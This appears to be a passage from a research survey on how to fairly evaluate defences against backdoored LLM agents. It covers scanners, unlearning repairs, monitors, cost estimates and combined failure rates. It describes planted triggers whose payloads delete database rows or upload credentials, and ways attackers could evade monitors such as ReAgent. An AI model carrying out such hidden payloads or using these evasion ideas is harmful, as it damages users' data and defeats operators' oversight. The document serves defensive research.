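All the defences should be tested on the same poisoned weights, because repeating an attack's recipe can produce backdoors of very different strength. In one experiment, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mix of data and changed only the random seed. The training losses ended within 0.007 of each other, but the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A team that tested its own defence on the model with the weakest backdoor and a rival's on the model with the strongest could mistake the effect of the seed for a better defence.

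Testers should also check that each attack works before they apply any defence. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues ran published attacks under the same conditions and found that some weight-editing attacks lose much of their effect on newer models. A backdoor that was supposed to transfer between languages failed completely on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

The poisoned agent must still work well enough that someone would use it. Six of the LoRA configurations that Huang and colleagues tried reached a 100% attack success rate but completed only 0% to 8% of ordinary tasks. A defender would reject such an agent for failing those tasks, so it is a poor test of a backdoor scanner.

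For each defence, the study should state what the defender receives, such as weights, clean examples, a reference model or examples of the payload. Huang and colleagues set a strict rule that the defender can't use the attacker's trigger or payload. Other defences need some idea of the payload, which is acceptable if the study says so and compares them with methods given the same information. The study should include a current method from every family that the defender's access allows. For a downloaded agent, that means at least a scanner, a repair method that works without knowledge of the trigger, and unlearning, either of a trigger that the scanner recovers or of a planted backdoor.

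Tuning every method equally is harder. Li and colleagues wrote separate ReAgent prompts for each kind of task and chose the number of worked examples by experiment. One of the examples showed a suspicious mismatch. They reported a single setting for pruning. A fairer study would try the same number of settings for every method. It would choose the settings on one group of backdoors and report results on another, because a defender can't tune a method against a trigger they don't know.

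The clean data should consist of tasks like those the agent will do, including tool calls and their results. Unsuitable data put clean fine-tuning at a disadvantage in the ReAgent tests, and did the same to Watch the Weights in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. Every method that needs clean examples should get the same ones.

A fair comparison needs clean agents as controls, trained in the same way but without the poison. Without them, testers might attribute a drop in benchmark scores to the backdoor when ordinary fine-tuning caused it. Running each defence on a clean agent also shows how many false alarms the defence raises and how much a repair reduces the utility of a model that was never poisoned. A repair that involves training needs a second control, in which the poisoned agent gets the same amount of ordinary clean training.

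Finally, each defence should face an attacker who knows how it works. Das and colleagues argue that defences tested only at poisoning rates of 5% or less may not withstand a malicious publisher, who can use far more poison. Attackers can also place the payload next to a normal answer in the training data, so that removing one might damage the other. An attacker might train the agent to write vague thoughts to evade ReAgent, or vary the payload to evade a scanner that looks for fixed text. The attacker should try as hard to break the new defence as the baselines, because untested weaknesses won't appear in the results.

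### Reporting the results together

A detector, a repair and a scanner affect an agent in different ways, but testers can compare them by their effect on whole tasks. They can measure the share of triggered tasks in which the payload runs and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completes without being blocked. The second share falls both when a detector raises false alarms and when a repair makes the model less capable, but testers should still report the false positive rate separately.

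Testing a scanner requires many models, because each scan gives one verdict on a whole model. Rejecting a poisoned model prevents all of its attacks, but rejecting a clean one deprives the user of a working agent. Testers should report how many poisoned and clean models the scanner rejects, along with task results for the models it accepts.

Reporting attack success without utility can hide how much a defence damaged the model. Das and colleagues treat it as a partial success for the attacker if a defender can remove the backdoor only by badly damaging the model. The same table should also show the resources each defence uses, with one-time use separated from use on every request. For the phone agents, Luo and colleagues estimate that clean fine-tuning takes about 2 GPU-hours, fine-pruning 4 and Neural Attention Distillation 6, but none of the three worked.

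### What monitoring and repair cost

Suppose a company's database assistant makes 10,000 harmless tool calls a day, in 1,000 tasks of ten calls each. The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend has a false positive rate of 1.73%, so the company can expect

10,000 × 0.0173 = 173 false alarms a day.

If someone spends two minutes on each alarm, the reviews take almost six hours a day, or about 2,100 hours a year. The company spends this time whether or not the model is poisoned.

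Now suppose the company instead repairs the model once, and the payload still appears in 5% of triggered tasks. Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor of their own and then unlearned it, which brought the attacker's backdoor below that rate in 35 of 40 runs. If the repair takes a few GPU-hours of training, it costs far less than checking alarms for a year.

The repair may also make more tasks fail. One of Huang and colleagues' two unlearning methods lowered task success by about four percentage points, which would mean about 40 more failed tasks a day for this company. The monitor would interrupt about 160 harmless tasks a day if its errors were independent, but a person could let those tasks continue.

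The better choice depends on how often the trigger appears and what the payload does. If the trigger appears in one task in 10,000, the company has about 36 triggered tasks a year, and after the repair the payload runs in about two of them. Restoring deleted rows from a backup twice a year is much cheaper than 2,100 hours of checking alarms. But if the trigger is a word like "update" that appears in a tenth of all tasks, the repaired assistant still deletes rows five times a day. If the payload uploads the company's credentials instead of deleting rows, one upload could cost more than the checking.

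This calculation also assumes that the company knows the repair left a 5% attack success rate. Without the real trigger, it can't measure that rate on its own model and has to rely on tests with other backdoors.

### Using a repair and a monitor together

A fair study should test four versions of each poisoned agent: undefended, repaired, monitored, and both repaired and monitored. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to test their repair alongside defences that protect the whole system.

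Multiplying the two failure rates is no substitute for the fourth test. Suppose the repair leaves the payload in 5% of triggered tasks, and the monitor misses 10% of the payloads produced by the unrepaired model. Multiplying gives a combined attack success rate of 0.5%, but this is correct only if the two kinds of failure are independent. In general,

P(payload runs) = P(repaired model produces it) × P(monitor misses it, given that the repaired model produced it).

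The second probability may not be 10%, because the payloads that survive the repair may be easier or harder to recognise. For example, suppose that in 1,000 triggered tasks the repair leaves 50 payloads, and that the monitor would have missed 100 without the repair. The table shows the possible results if the repair doesn't change how the remaining payloads look.

| How the failures overlap | Payloads that get past both | Combined ASR |
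|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches all 50 remaining payloads | 0 | 0% |
| The failures are independent | 5 | 0.5% |
| The monitor misses all 50 remaining payloads | 50 | 5% |

In the last case, the monitor adds no protection against the backdoor and still raises its 173 false alarms a day.

Monitors and the repaired assistant may fail on some of the same cases. Monitors tend to miss payloads that fit the user's request, and the repaired assistant may be most likely to delete rows when the user has asked it to tidy up a table, because a deletion is then plausible even without the trigger.

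Averages can also hide differences between backdoors. If the attack success rate averages 5% after a repair, the repair might have left every backdoor working 5% of the time, or it might have erased 19 out of 20 and left the last one working every time. The repair does nothing for a company whose model contains that last backdoor, so the monitor is the only defence, and it lets 10% of the payloads through. Studies should therefore report the combined result for each backdoor as well as the average.

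The monitor's false positive rate also needs measuring again, because a repaired agent may write different commands for the same harmless requests, and the monitor may flag more or fewer of them.
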